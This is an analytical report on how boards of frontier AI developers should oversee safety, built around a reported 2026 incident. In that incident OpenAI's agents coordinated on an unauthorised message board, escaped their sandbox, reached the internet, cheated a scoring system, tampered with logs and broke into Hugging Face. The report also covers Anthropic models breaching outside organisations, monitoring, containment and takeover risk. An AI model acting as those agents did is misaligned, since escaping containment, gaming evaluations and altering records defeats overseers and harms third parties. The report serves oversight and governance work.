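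The fourth decision comes after a serious incident, when the company wants to restart whatever it stopped. Executives are under particular pressure then, because expensive computers are idle and the engineers believe they have fixed the fault. In July OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal server. The agents regained internet access within about a day.

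Scheduled board decisions are too slow to respond to an attack in progress. If directors review a run every 30 days, a problem that starts at a random time will go unreviewed for 15 days on average, and the attack on Hugging Face took three days. The board has to decide in advance who may stop a run without asking permission, and then check that those people use the authority.

### Safety cases before training continues

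Other industries use safety cases for this kind of decision. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to safety-critical industries and examine how they should work for frontier AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

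On 28 September 2026 OpenAI adopted much of this idea for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because they are harder to write for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants, since each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

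The Hugging Face incident shows how such a case could work. Suppose OpenAI had written one in early May. Its main claim might have been that agents in training could not reach the internet, with the network restrictions and tests of them as evidence. That claim would have depended on the assumption that agents could use the internal software package server only to fetch packages. By 26 May, agents had used that server to reach the internet, and staff had seen forbidden internet access. If the assumption had been written down, somebody should have recognised that the argument no longer held, and the run would have had no valid permission to continue.

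The guidelines have three main parts, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers should avoid rewarding cheating, for example by fixing faulty training tasks and penalising attempts to hack the test environment. They should contain the model and repeatedly attack their own defences with versions of the model taken from the run. They should also monitor the model live, with alerts that can pause the run automatically. OpenAI also wants agents' transcripts kept in storage that nobody can alter, so that investigators can trust them.

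Several senior managers would review each safety case, and each could veto the run. Yang (2026), writing for the Chinese outlet DoNews, lists a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. Individual vetoes improve on a single decision by the chief executive, because one worried reviewer can stop a run. But all three reviewers work for the management that the board supervises, and if none of them objects, the directors may never learn that the decision was close.

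The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so the move to internal deployment needs a separate argument. The people who want the run to go ahead will normally write the case for it. Directors could ask them to add a list of the assumptions that would invalidate the case if false, and a short objection written by someone with no stake in the run. By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, so directors could ask to see one and compare its assumptions with the incident log.

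### Stolen weights and agents that break out

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without any of the company's safeguards. A company that is well protected against such theft can still fail to stop the model itself from breaking out, as OpenAI's agents did.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) for the research organisation RAND, provides the best-known measure of protection against theft. It sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should be able to stop.

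| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
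| 5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The scale is useful to directors because it lets them ask which attackers the company could keep out, rather than whether its security is good. Developers answer that question with varying precision. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended RAND levels for particular capability thresholds. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, it said they should stop most attackers, including criminal groups, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and states that singled the company out. That is probably near level 3. For Astra, OpenAI listed measures such as isolated testing environments, encryption, stronger protection for the weights and additional monitoring. The list doesn't specify any attackers, so a director can't tell from it whether the measures would stop a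 criminal group or only slow it down.

RAND's levels offer much less guidance on containing a model, because most of the attackers they describe start outside the company, whereas an agent in training already runs on the company's computers. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. OpenAI has not reported that they copied any weights, but a director should ask whether an agent with that much access could have. The answer would show how far protecting weights and containing models depend on each other.

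In both cases, the results of an attack are better evidence than a list of controls. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox (the isolated computer environment) that its agents escaped from. That statement could have gone to the board in June and been true. The board would have learned far more from knowing who had attacked the sandbox, for how long, with what starting access, how far they got, and whether anyone had repeated the attack after the repairs.

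OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents from which they should be isolated. This tests the defences against the kind of attacker they must contain. Because the company runs the test and reports the results itself, a board should also want an outside team to attack the same system and report directly to the directors. Even then, a failed attack shows only that one team failed with the time and tools it had. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who said that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

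### What OpenAI's staff knew before the attack

The agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to do well on a test. When they got stuck, they looked for answers elsewhere, left messages for one another on an internal server, and eventually decided that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on any of the tasks. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs.

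The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and its shorter summary.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note asking other agents for a missing file | OpenAI reports no sighting by staff until late May |
| About 26 May | Agents exchanged notes and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
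| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the server | Responders traced a security alert to the hacking evaluation and the message board; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy activity by agents crashed the server | Responders found the takeover, rebuilt the server and let evaluations restart |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and built a new message board | OpenAI reports no response |
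| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
| 16–17 July | Agents had turned to OpenAI's own networks | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19–21 July | Agents took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to stop the evaluation; they made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it the next day |
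| 26 August | | OpenAI published its report, as did METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation |

OpenAI's staff had three chances to recognise the problem before the attack. One team saw the agents' messages in late May. The responders of 27 June knew about the message board and connected it to the evaluation. Yet OpenAI says the leaders who handled the takeover on 5 July did not know about the message board or appreciate what the communication meant. Information failed to pass between teams before anyone could have decided whether to tell a director.

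OpenAI accepts that some early signs "should have triggered an earlier response". The public depends on the company's own account of what staff knew in May. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came from three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI. The company asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Redwood Research's version of the report (2026) gives the dates as 26 June to 13 July. Either way, the period starts at least a month after the first sighting.

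Neither of OpenAI's timelines includes the date when directors were told. During the response, teams reported regularly to executive leadership. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that by 24 July the company was saying that the SSC oversaw its review, so the committee presumably knew by then. In one version of its July disclosure, OpenAI promised to go through the findings with the committee after the review, which sounds like a weaker role than overseeing it. Not For Private Gain points out that the public does not know whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings.

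### A rule that would have carried the May warning

A rule requiring staff to tell the board about "serious" incidents would probably have failed in May, because staff did not realise that what they had seen was serious. The rule has to name events that people can recognise without understanding their importance. Naming two would have been enough: a model reaching the internet when its task forbids it, and agents exchanging messages when they should be isolated. The team saw both in late May. If staff had been required to report them to the SSC's chair within 24 hours, Kolter would have heard around 27 May, more than six weeks before the attack.

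Improving the monitoring software would have helped less than using it more widely. OpenAI had software that read agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Management could truthfully have told directors in June that it monitored many of its major training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but directors also needed to know what it did not monitor.

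The right warning is easy to pick out after the event. Models cheat on tests so often that a board that received every case would soon stop reading. If a company's models made a million attempts at tasks each week and tried to cross a boundary in one of every 10,000, the directors would get 100 reports a week. Failed tries should go into a regular count, while successful ones should go to the board at once. Even this rule might produce too many reports, since one OpenAI employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". But if successful escapes were too common to report individually, the directors badly needed to know that.

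An early report would not have guaranteed a different result either, since Kolter might have accepted an assurance that engineers were dealing with the problem. But it would at least have given him a reason to ask whether anyone had shown that agents could no longer get out, and to ask again before the restart on 7 July.

Since the attack, OpenAI has tightened its internal rules. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag a concern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, so directors should notice if its budget shrinks. OpenAI is also drawing up triggers for escalation and deciding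 who may stop a run or approve a restart. The plan as described assigns duties to staff but does not specify which incidents must go to the SSC.

The clean-up shows why directors should treat early assurances as provisional. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that all work with the prototype's model family had stopped. On 29 July it found another version still running and shut it down. A board told on 23 July that all such work had stopped would have been misinformed for six days, probably without anyone meaning to mislead it.

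### Breaches at Anthropic and the Medicare delay

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The evaluations were misconfigured, and Not For Private Gain describes the models as accidentally left outside a sandbox. OpenAI's agents had to defeat a barrier, while the barrier that should have contained Anthropic's models was missing. A missing barrier is simpler to prevent, because someone other than the team running the test can check the connection before it starts, and a director can ask for the signed record of that check.

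People outside a company may also learn about incidents late. Australia's government, for example, learned about an AI system's access to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, only after a delay. An escalation rule should set a deadline for telling victims and governments, and require management to inform the board if it misses the deadline.

### What the board should receive, and how quickly

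A frontier developer's safety committee could reasonably expect a short report every month, with the same headings each time so that management cannot quietly drop a bad one. It should contain:

- every large training run in progress or planned, with the date of its latest safety case and the name of the person who can stop it;
- the share of training, testing and internal use that monitors cover, with a list of what they leave out;
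- the number of times models tried to cross a boundary and the number of times they succeeded, compared with previous months;
- the latest attempts to steal weights or escape containment in tests, including the attackers' starting access, their time limit and any repairs that nobody has retested;
- the number of serious alerts that staff answered late, and every restart after a pause, with the name of whoever approved it.

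Internal audit should check a sample of these figures against the original logs, so that directors can learn of any discrepancies without having to understand the logs themselves.

Some events should reach the committee's chair within hours, even if staff think they have the problem under control:

- a model enters an outside system, or reaches the internet, without permission;
- agents that should be isolated coordinate with one another;
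- a model gains administrator control, disables monitoring or alters records;
- someone copies model weights without authorisation, or staff suspect it;
- an outside organisation reports an attack that may have come from the company's models;
- a manager overrides a required pause or restarts work before the agreed review.

The head of security, or whoever is on call, should send the message directly to the chair and copy in the chief executive. The message should not wait for an agreed explanation, because OpenAI needed weeks to work out what had happened. The first message only needs to give the known facts, what is still running, and who has the authority to stop it.

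## Whether directors have the expertise and the incentives

An urgent message to a committee's chair is useful only if the chair has the expertise to understand it and is willing to act on it. That willingness depends partly on incentives, meaning what a director could gain or lose, in money or standing, by going along with management or opposing it.

### Three kinds of expertise

If a model reached the internet during a test in which this was forbidden, a director who is a machine-learning researcher would want to know how it did so and whether its training had rewarded similar attempts. A director with this expertise can read the test results without needing a manager to explain them.

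Someone who had run a drug company or a military cyber command might ask how often this had happened before, who could have stopped the test, and why they had not. People learn to ask these questions by working in hazardous organisations, where small warnings tend to get lost. The same questions would have been good ones to ask in May 2026, when OpenAI's staff first saw the agents' message board.

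To know whose judgement to trust, directors need to find out who saw the facts first-hand, who has a stake in the answer, and who disagrees. A trial lawyer who knows little about AI or accident prevention might still notice that the manager giving the briefing is also responsible for the launch date. Trans Union's directors had plenty of business experience in 1980, but none of them questioned the finance chief, who thought the sale price was too low.

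Expertise in one area is a poor substitute for expertise in another. Ilya Sutskever had technical knowledge as OpenAI's chief scientist, but he still relied on second-hand claims in his memo about Sam Altman.

### What the members bring

The table covers OpenAI's SSC, Anthropic's board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) as of autumn 2026. The OpenAI members' backgrounds come mainly from Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), and the trustees' mainly from Kahn. The last column is a rough judgement based on each person's career.

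| Body | Member | Background | Main expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSC | Zico Kolter, chair | Heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department | Technology |
| SSC | Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher and government adviser | Technology |
| SSC | Paul Nakasone | Led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command | Hazardous organisations |
| SSC | Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora; former technology chief of Facebook | Technology companies; whom to trust |
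| SSC (named in 2024) | Nicole Seligman | Trial lawyer; former general counsel of Sony | Whom to trust |
| Anthropic board | Vas Narasimhan | Runs the drug company Novartis | Hazardous organisations |
| Anthropic board | Chris Liddell | Former White House official | Whom to trust |
| Anthropic board | Reed Hastings | Co-founded Netflix; lead independent director | Technology companies; whom to trust |
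| Anthropic board | Yasmin Razavi | Venture investor | Whom to trust |
| Anthropic board | Dario Amodei | Chief executive and AI researcher | Technology |
| Anthropic board | Daniela Amodei | President of Anthropic | Inside knowledge of the company |
| LTBT | Neil Buddy Shah, chair | Runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Whom to trust |
| LTBT | Richard Fontaine | Runs a national security think tank | Security policy; whom to trust |
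| LTBT | Ben Bernanke | Chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 | Crises in complex systems |
| LTBT | Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | Scientific evidence in general |

The SSC has the strongest technical knowledge outside management. When OpenAI appointed Kolter, it described his research on automated ways to evaluate the robustness of AI models, which is close to what a director needs to judge a jailbreak test. Nakasone ran agencies of the kind that might try to steal a model's weights, so he is unlikely to accept a list of security controls as proof that the weights are secure. Seligman managed the aftermath of the 2014 Sony Pictures hack. Fortune (2024) listed her as a member of the committee, but some more recent accounts do not mention her seat.

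Anthropic's board is weaker in independent AI expertise. The director who knows most about AI is Dario Amodei, the chief executive, whom the others are supposed to supervise. Neither Narasimhan nor Liddell, who make up the safety and risk committee, is an AI researcher. Narasimhan comes from the drug industry, which must produce trial evidence before it can sell a product, so he may be quick to notice when a safety claim has little evidence behind it. But he and Liddell would need someone else to tell them whether a test of a model's hacking ability was any good, and at present the obvious people to ask work for Amodei.

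Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company intends the trust to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees cover the last three reasonably well, but none of them has made a career in AI safety. Stubbs probably comes closest. He helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. The gap matters less for trustees than it would for directors, because trustees choose directors and do not vote on models. They still need to recognise a good AI expert when choosing, and the empty fifth seat gives them a chance to add an expert to the trust itself.

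Nobody in the table comes from nuclear power or aviation, the industries with the longest experience of preventing rare disasters. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, an oncologist who led cancer drug development at Genentech, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but OpenAI did not name her to the SSC in 2024.

### Why Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government.

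In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce that risk if it rose to the occasion, and that he could give the committee expertise at a critical moment. He added that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

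Christiano's argument for urgency starts with AI systems that do AI research. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to automate such research fully within 18 months. Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Once it happens, better AI systems would be better at research, and so would produce still better systems. He thinks this feedback might be strong enough to overcome shortages of computing power and the growing difficulty of finding improvements. In that case, the industry could make more progress in algorithms in six months than it has in the almost ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

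The second part of his argument is that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could teach them to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. Christiano believes the recent public incidents show that this is more than a theoretical possibility. If a company built superintelligent AI without more robust alignment, he expects people would permanently lose control of it, and most of them could die.

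He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Taken literally, these figures imply that the risk rises to nearly 6% a year in the second and third years. He warned against reading much precision into the numbers, which express his beliefs and do not come from a model. They also concern a catastrophe from rapid AI progress in general, so a director could not use them as the risk of any particular OpenAI release.

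Christiano has a vote on the Foundation's board but is only an observer on the board of OpenAI's operating company. OpenAI promised in *Our structure* that a second Foundation director would join Kolter in this position within a year of the October 2025 restructuring, and Christiano's appointment presumably keeps that promise. If all four members from 2024 are still on the committee, three of its five members also vote on the company's board.

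The OpenAI Foundation added in a footnote that "as a Senior Technical Advisor", Christiano will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He holds that title at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests frontier models, so the recusals seem to restrict his government work and leave him free to take part in the SSC's decisions. If they applied to the committee, he would have almost nothing to do there. The recusals make sense because without them a government evaluator would be judging a company he helps to govern, or seeing confidential information about its competitors. However, they also mean that the government loses an experienced evaluator.

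The appointment also partly offsets the loss of worried staff through evaporative cooling. Christiano left OpenAI years ago and has returned in a position to question management. He can compare its account with his own public estimate of the danger, but he will still depend on the company for most of his facts. He has said he is encouraged by how seriously the board and leadership take these issues, and he will have to keep checking that impression.

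### Whether to appoint an expert at all

Many corporate lawyers would advise most companies not to look for a director like Christiano. Gesser and colleagues, of the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, point out that few people have both deep knowledge of AI and the qualities that make a good public company director. Board seats are also limited, so an AI expert may displace someone who understands another serious risk, such as cybersecurity.

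Gesser and colleagues' most interesting objection to appointing an AI expert to the board is that the other directors may defer to that person, ask fewer hard questions and feel less need to learn about AI themselves. The board would then depend on one of its own members instead of on management. Experts may also own shares in AI companies or do business with them. Gesser and colleagues don't regard any of this as decisive and would still welcome a candidate with the right experience and character.

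They also argue that AI is so fundamental to the business that the board needs an expert at only a "very small" percentage of companies. Frontier developers clearly belong to that group, and an AI expert on their boards is no more unusual than an engineer on the board of an aircraft maker. A supermarket that uses AI to forecast demand can treat it as one risk among many, and can change supplier if the software fails. At Anthropic or OpenAI, nearly every large risk the board must judge comes from AI, including most of the cybersecurity risks.

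The release of GPT-6 Astra shows what a specialist director could add. Bad behaviour fell, but so did OpenAI's ability to monitor the model's reasoning, which made the improvement harder to believe. An ordinary director could have asked whether Astra passed its tests, but it would probably have taken a specialist to see that the two changes had to be considered together.

Other directors may still defer to an expert on the board, but the board can reduce that danger by appointing at least two experts who don't think alike. If Kolter and Christiano disagreed about a model, the other members would have to understand why. Two experts from the same circle of researchers might give the board the same opinion.

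Board Agenda reported in December 2023 that Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, thinks boards of AI companies need "cognitive distance", meaning that some directors should see AI's risks differently from the people who build it. He suggested that the board that fired Altman may have had too little distance because so many of its members were AI experts, and that the more conventional businesspeople who replaced them might have too little as well. This is a good reason to mix backgrounds but a weaker reason to leave experts out, because a director who is distant from the technology but cannot follow the evidence will probably accept management's view of it.

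### What happened when banks had expert directors

Banking offers the best evidence, because many banks with different boards faced the same disaster. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, studied independent directors at US banks before and during the 2007–2008 financial crisis. They classed directors as financial experts if they had held jobs such as bank executive or company finance chief.

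Banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis, as measured by both their balance sheets and their share price movements. They did slightly better than other banks in the good years and much worse during the crisis. The experts seem to have understood the risky strategies and supported them because they seemed likely to make money for shareholders. The researchers found that the pattern did not come from powerful chief executives choosing compliant experts.

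Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at more than seventy large US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) from 1995 to 2010. A company scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive and earned a lot compared with the chief executive, if the board's risk committee met often, and if that committee included an independent director with banking or finance experience.

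Banks that scored higher on the index before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better results during it. They also had lower tail risk, which the researchers measured by a bank's average share-price return on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Financial expertise across the whole board was associated with more risk, but the index, which includes having a financial expert on the risk committee and a powerful risk officer, was associated with less. Because the index combines several features, it can't show how much the expert contributed.

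Neither study proves cause and effect. A cautious bank might appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid risky loans, so the officer might appear to cause caution that was already there. Banks that already took more risks might also have attracted directors from finance. Both studies rely heavily on a single crisis, in which losses came largely from housing, and a different shock might have hurt different banks.

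The findings carry over to AI only in part. Bankers misjudged risk despite having decades of data on loan losses, and AI developers have no record of past catastrophes to learn from, so there is reason to doubt that expertise alone will protect a board. But "financial expert" in these studies mostly meant somebody who had succeeded in the business. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a successful AI entrepreneur, who might well support a bold release. The banking results are weaker evidence of how an alignment researcher would vote, because that person has spent a career studying how models fail.

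The second study suggests that an expert on the SSC or on Anthropic's safety and risk committee is likely to achieve more if the company also has a senior executive whose job is to limit risk and whose pay and rank make it possible to stand up to colleagues. Most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored did not mention such a post.

### Directors with shares and trustees without

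Almost any director would vote against a release that executives themselves called reckless. Incentives matter more when executives call the release reasonable and the evidence is mixed, because directors can then believe whatever suits them without feeling dishonest.

Shares are the easiest incentive to measure. According to Financial Express, Dario Amodei held about 245 million Class A shares at the end of September 2026 and Daniela Amodei about 241 million, including some stock options. If a delayed release lowered Anthropic's share price by $1, the two of them would lose about $487 million on paper. They would not necessarily put the money first, and people that wealthy may care more about other things, but no nuclear plant supervisor has nearly as much money at stake in keeping the plant running.

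Anthropic's trustees have no such stake. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, reports that they should hold no Anthropic shares, take no part of its profits and be paid only for their time. A trustee can therefore support a costly delay without losing money. However, this arrangement gives trustees no particular reason to work hard, whereas shareholders have a reason to read the accounts. Trustees might also go along with management simply because disagreement is tiring.

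Shares can also encourage caution, especially if a director cannot sell them for many years. A director who must keep the shares for a decade will lose money if a release ruins the company in year three, while one who can sell next month mainly wants the launch to go well. The safest way to pay an outside director is probably a fee that does not depend on the share price. If a company insists on paying in shares, a long holding period would help. Investors can check much of this for a listed company in its public filings, which disclose directors' holdings.

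Someone who owns no shares in a company can still have an interest in its success. Altman holds no equity in OpenAI, according to Inside Philanthropy, and his fortune lies in some 400 other companies. But his position and public standing depend on OpenAI's success, and the value of some of those companies may too.

### The OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company

OpenAI's arrangement creates a conflict of interest for the institution as well as for individuals. The OpenAI Foundation controls the company and is supposed to hold it to its mission, but the Foundation's wealth consists almost entirely of shares in that company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed in October 2025.

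Suppose the SSC delayed a model and the company's value fell by 5% from its level at the restructuring. The Foundation would lose about $6.5 billion on paper, more than six times the $1 billion that Taylor has suggested it might give away in 2026. Its directors would be giving up money for research on diseases such as Alzheimer's. Protecting that money is a much more sympathetic reason to favour a release than personal profit, and it may be harder to resist because directors can feel unselfish while they argue for the launch.

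The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The warrant pays nothing whether the price rises ninefold or the company collapses. On its own, it rewards a strategy with a small chance of enormous success over one that reliably produces moderate growth. But the 15-year wait gives the Foundation a reason to be cautious, because a disaster in the meantime could wipe out the value of both the warrant and its shares.

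Taylor sees the connection as an advantage, because the company's success will pay for the Foundation's charitable work. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that some observers compare the Foundation with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charity that controls drug companies and spends its returns largely on research and health, though critics see important differences. Even a close match would provide limited reassurance, because outside regulators decide whether a new drug can be sold and can stop an unsafe one even if the Danish foundation's directors don't.

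The attorneys general's condition that safety come before financial considerations formally addresses this conflict. Keeping Kolter and Christiano off the company's board separates them from its investors, but this helps less than it may appear to because they still sit on the Foundation's board, which has to look after the $130 billion stake. The Foundation could reduce the conflict by gradually selling shares and holding other assets, as long as it kept the special rights that let it appoint the company's directors.

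### Jobs, time, reputation and the cost of saying no

Directors also depend on the people who appoint them. At Anthropic, directors chosen by the trust need the trustees' continued support, and those whose seats depend on the founders' votes need the founders' support. The Foundation's directors largely choose one another. If a director objects too often, colleagues may prefer someone more agreeable, and this can discourage objections even if nobody makes a threat.

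Many directors have businesses of their own. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI start-up, and could benefit if the technology spreads quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI put two bank CEOs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, on both of its boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, saw the appointments as preparation for public investors. Vélez and Vince may know a great deal about managing risk in a regulated industry, which would be useful on a safety committee. Their banks may also buy AI services, and the other directors should know who supplies them before either man votes on a question that affects a supplier.

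Their full-time jobs also limit the time they can give to oversight. Kolter runs a university department, D'Angelo a technology company and Narasimhan one of the world's largest drug makers. If a committee member can spare 15 hours a month and a release file takes 10 hours to read properly, five hours are left for training runs, security, incidents and conversations with staff. A director short of time will naturally prefer a clear summary, which management writes. Tallarita thinks AI companies' boards should strongly reward directors who put in the time. A company could do this by paying a few members of its safety committee to work two or three days a week.

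Reputation can make a director more careful or more timid. Christiano is known for his work on alignment, so approving a model that later caused a disaster would badly damage his reputation. Blocking a model that turned out to be harmless would also be embarrassing, and that mistake would be far more likely to come to light. If a director stops a dangerous release, nobody can prove that it would have caused a disaster, and rivals may make the decision look foolish by releasing similar models without trouble.

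Fear of being sued does little to correct this. Delaware courts judge how directors made a decision rather than how it turned out, so a director worried mainly about personal liability will want complete minutes and a recommendation from management, and may feel safer voting with the chief executive than against.

Directors who oppose a popular chief executive also risk losing their seats. Of the four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, only D'Angelo is still on the board. Directors who have joined since then could avoid some of that board's mistakes, but they know that they too could lose their seats if they act.

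Written limits can make it easier for a director to object. If the committee agreed in May to delay any model whose misbehaviour escaped the monitors more than a set share of the time, a director who objects in August is applying a rule the chief executive has already accepted. Without the rule, the same objection can sound like a personal attack on the chief executive's judgement. Acting as a group also helps, because no single member is to blame for a delay that all of them approved.

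### Tallarita's case against relying on boards

Tallarita would still doubt that directors could be trusted with a catastrophic risk, even if they were experts with plenty of time and no shares. He argued in 2023 that corporate governance cannot handle such risks, that even creative structures cannot replace public regulation in the long term, and that if AI became uncontrollable it would be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug".

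The economic reason is that much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Take an invented release that will raise a company's value by 10% if it goes well. There is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that makes the company worthless and costs outsiders 50 times what the company was worth. For shareholders, the expected result is

0.99 × 10% − 0.01 × 100% = +8.9%

so a board that served only them would approve. The expected harm to outsiders equals 50% of the company's value, more than five times the shareholders' gain. No amount of expertise would change the vote, because the directors have not misunderstood anything. They are answering the question that shareholders want them to answer.

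Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, so their directors must consider the people their conduct affects. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warns investors its mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Anthropic's trustees also gain nothing from a higher share price. Such a board could do better without weighing outsiders and shareholders equally. In the example, it would reject the release if it gave a dollar of harm to outsiders more than about 18% of the weight it gave a dollar of shareholders' gain, since 18% of the harm of 50 is roughly the gain of 9.

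Tallarita argues that the profit motive tends to gradually overcome structures designed to contain it, which he calls "amoral drift", a term he borrows from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. In 2023 he knew of no structure that could prevent this. He also thought that directors needed more than independence from executives and investors. They needed positive reasons to pursue the social goal, perhaps including outside scrutiny of their decisions. By 2026 the trust had elected a majority of Anthropic's board, which it had not done when he wrote, but it has not yet had to defend an expensive delay in public. The question of what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts with profit was still open days before Anthropic's shares began trading, when Frazier (2026) discussed it with Tallarita in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*.

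The calculation is also vulnerable because it relies on management's estimate of the risk. Suppose management tells the board that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% rather than 1%. The expected harm to outsiders falls to 5% of the company's value, while shareholders still expect to gain nearly 10%. Even directors who cared equally about outsiders and shareholders would now approve. In this example, their vote changes at a risk of about 0.2%, and nobody can measure the risk from a frontier model that precisely. A board with an excellent mission can therefore make the same decision as a purely commercial one if it accepts an optimistic estimate from the people who want to launch.

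Competition also limits what a good board can do. If Anthropic's directors refuse to release a model and a competitor releases a similar one, Anthropic loses the revenue and the public may be hardly any safer. thezvi reads Anthropic's registration statement as a commitment to host outside evaluators unilaterally, but to slow down only if the rest of the industry does. thezvi also reads it as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Directors who believed that claim would find it very hard to vote for a long pause.

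Tallarita accepts that good corporate governance can help until governments take over. Christiano similarly believes that bringing the risk down to an acceptable level will take domestic and international coordination, but that developers can meanwhile improve their safeguards, slow down where necessary and publish evidence that others can check. They differ mainly in how much they expect from a board during that period. How much a board can contribute depends a good deal on whether its directors can get an estimate of the risk from someone other than management.

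## Ways for a board to get independent judgement

Directors who want a second opinion on a model's risks can turn to internal auditors, outside evaluators, advisers of their own, or the staff who did the work. Any of these may still depend on management. Five questions help to show how much:

1. Who hires the source, and who can end the arrangement? People who want to be invited back have a reason to please whoever decides.
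2. Who sets the scope? An honest investigator who may look at only one week of records cannot report on the week before.
3. What may the source see? Checking management's summary is a much weaker test than reading the logs behind it.
4. Who can edit the report?
5. Who receives it first? Whoever does can prepare an answer, or argue for changes, before the directors know there is a problem.

WilmerHale's review of Sam Altman's dismissal is a mixed example of independent judgement. Directors rather than executives chose the firm, but the same directors controlled what the public saw of its findings.

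### The audit committee as a model

American law already answers these questions well for company accounts. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so Andersen had a lot to lose by upsetting Enron's managers. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 301 makes a committee of independent directors at each listed company responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the outside auditor, who reports directly to that committee. The committee must also have a procedure for receiving complaints about accounting, including anonymous ones from employees. It can hire its own lawyers and advisers, and the company must provide as much money for them as the committee decides it needs.

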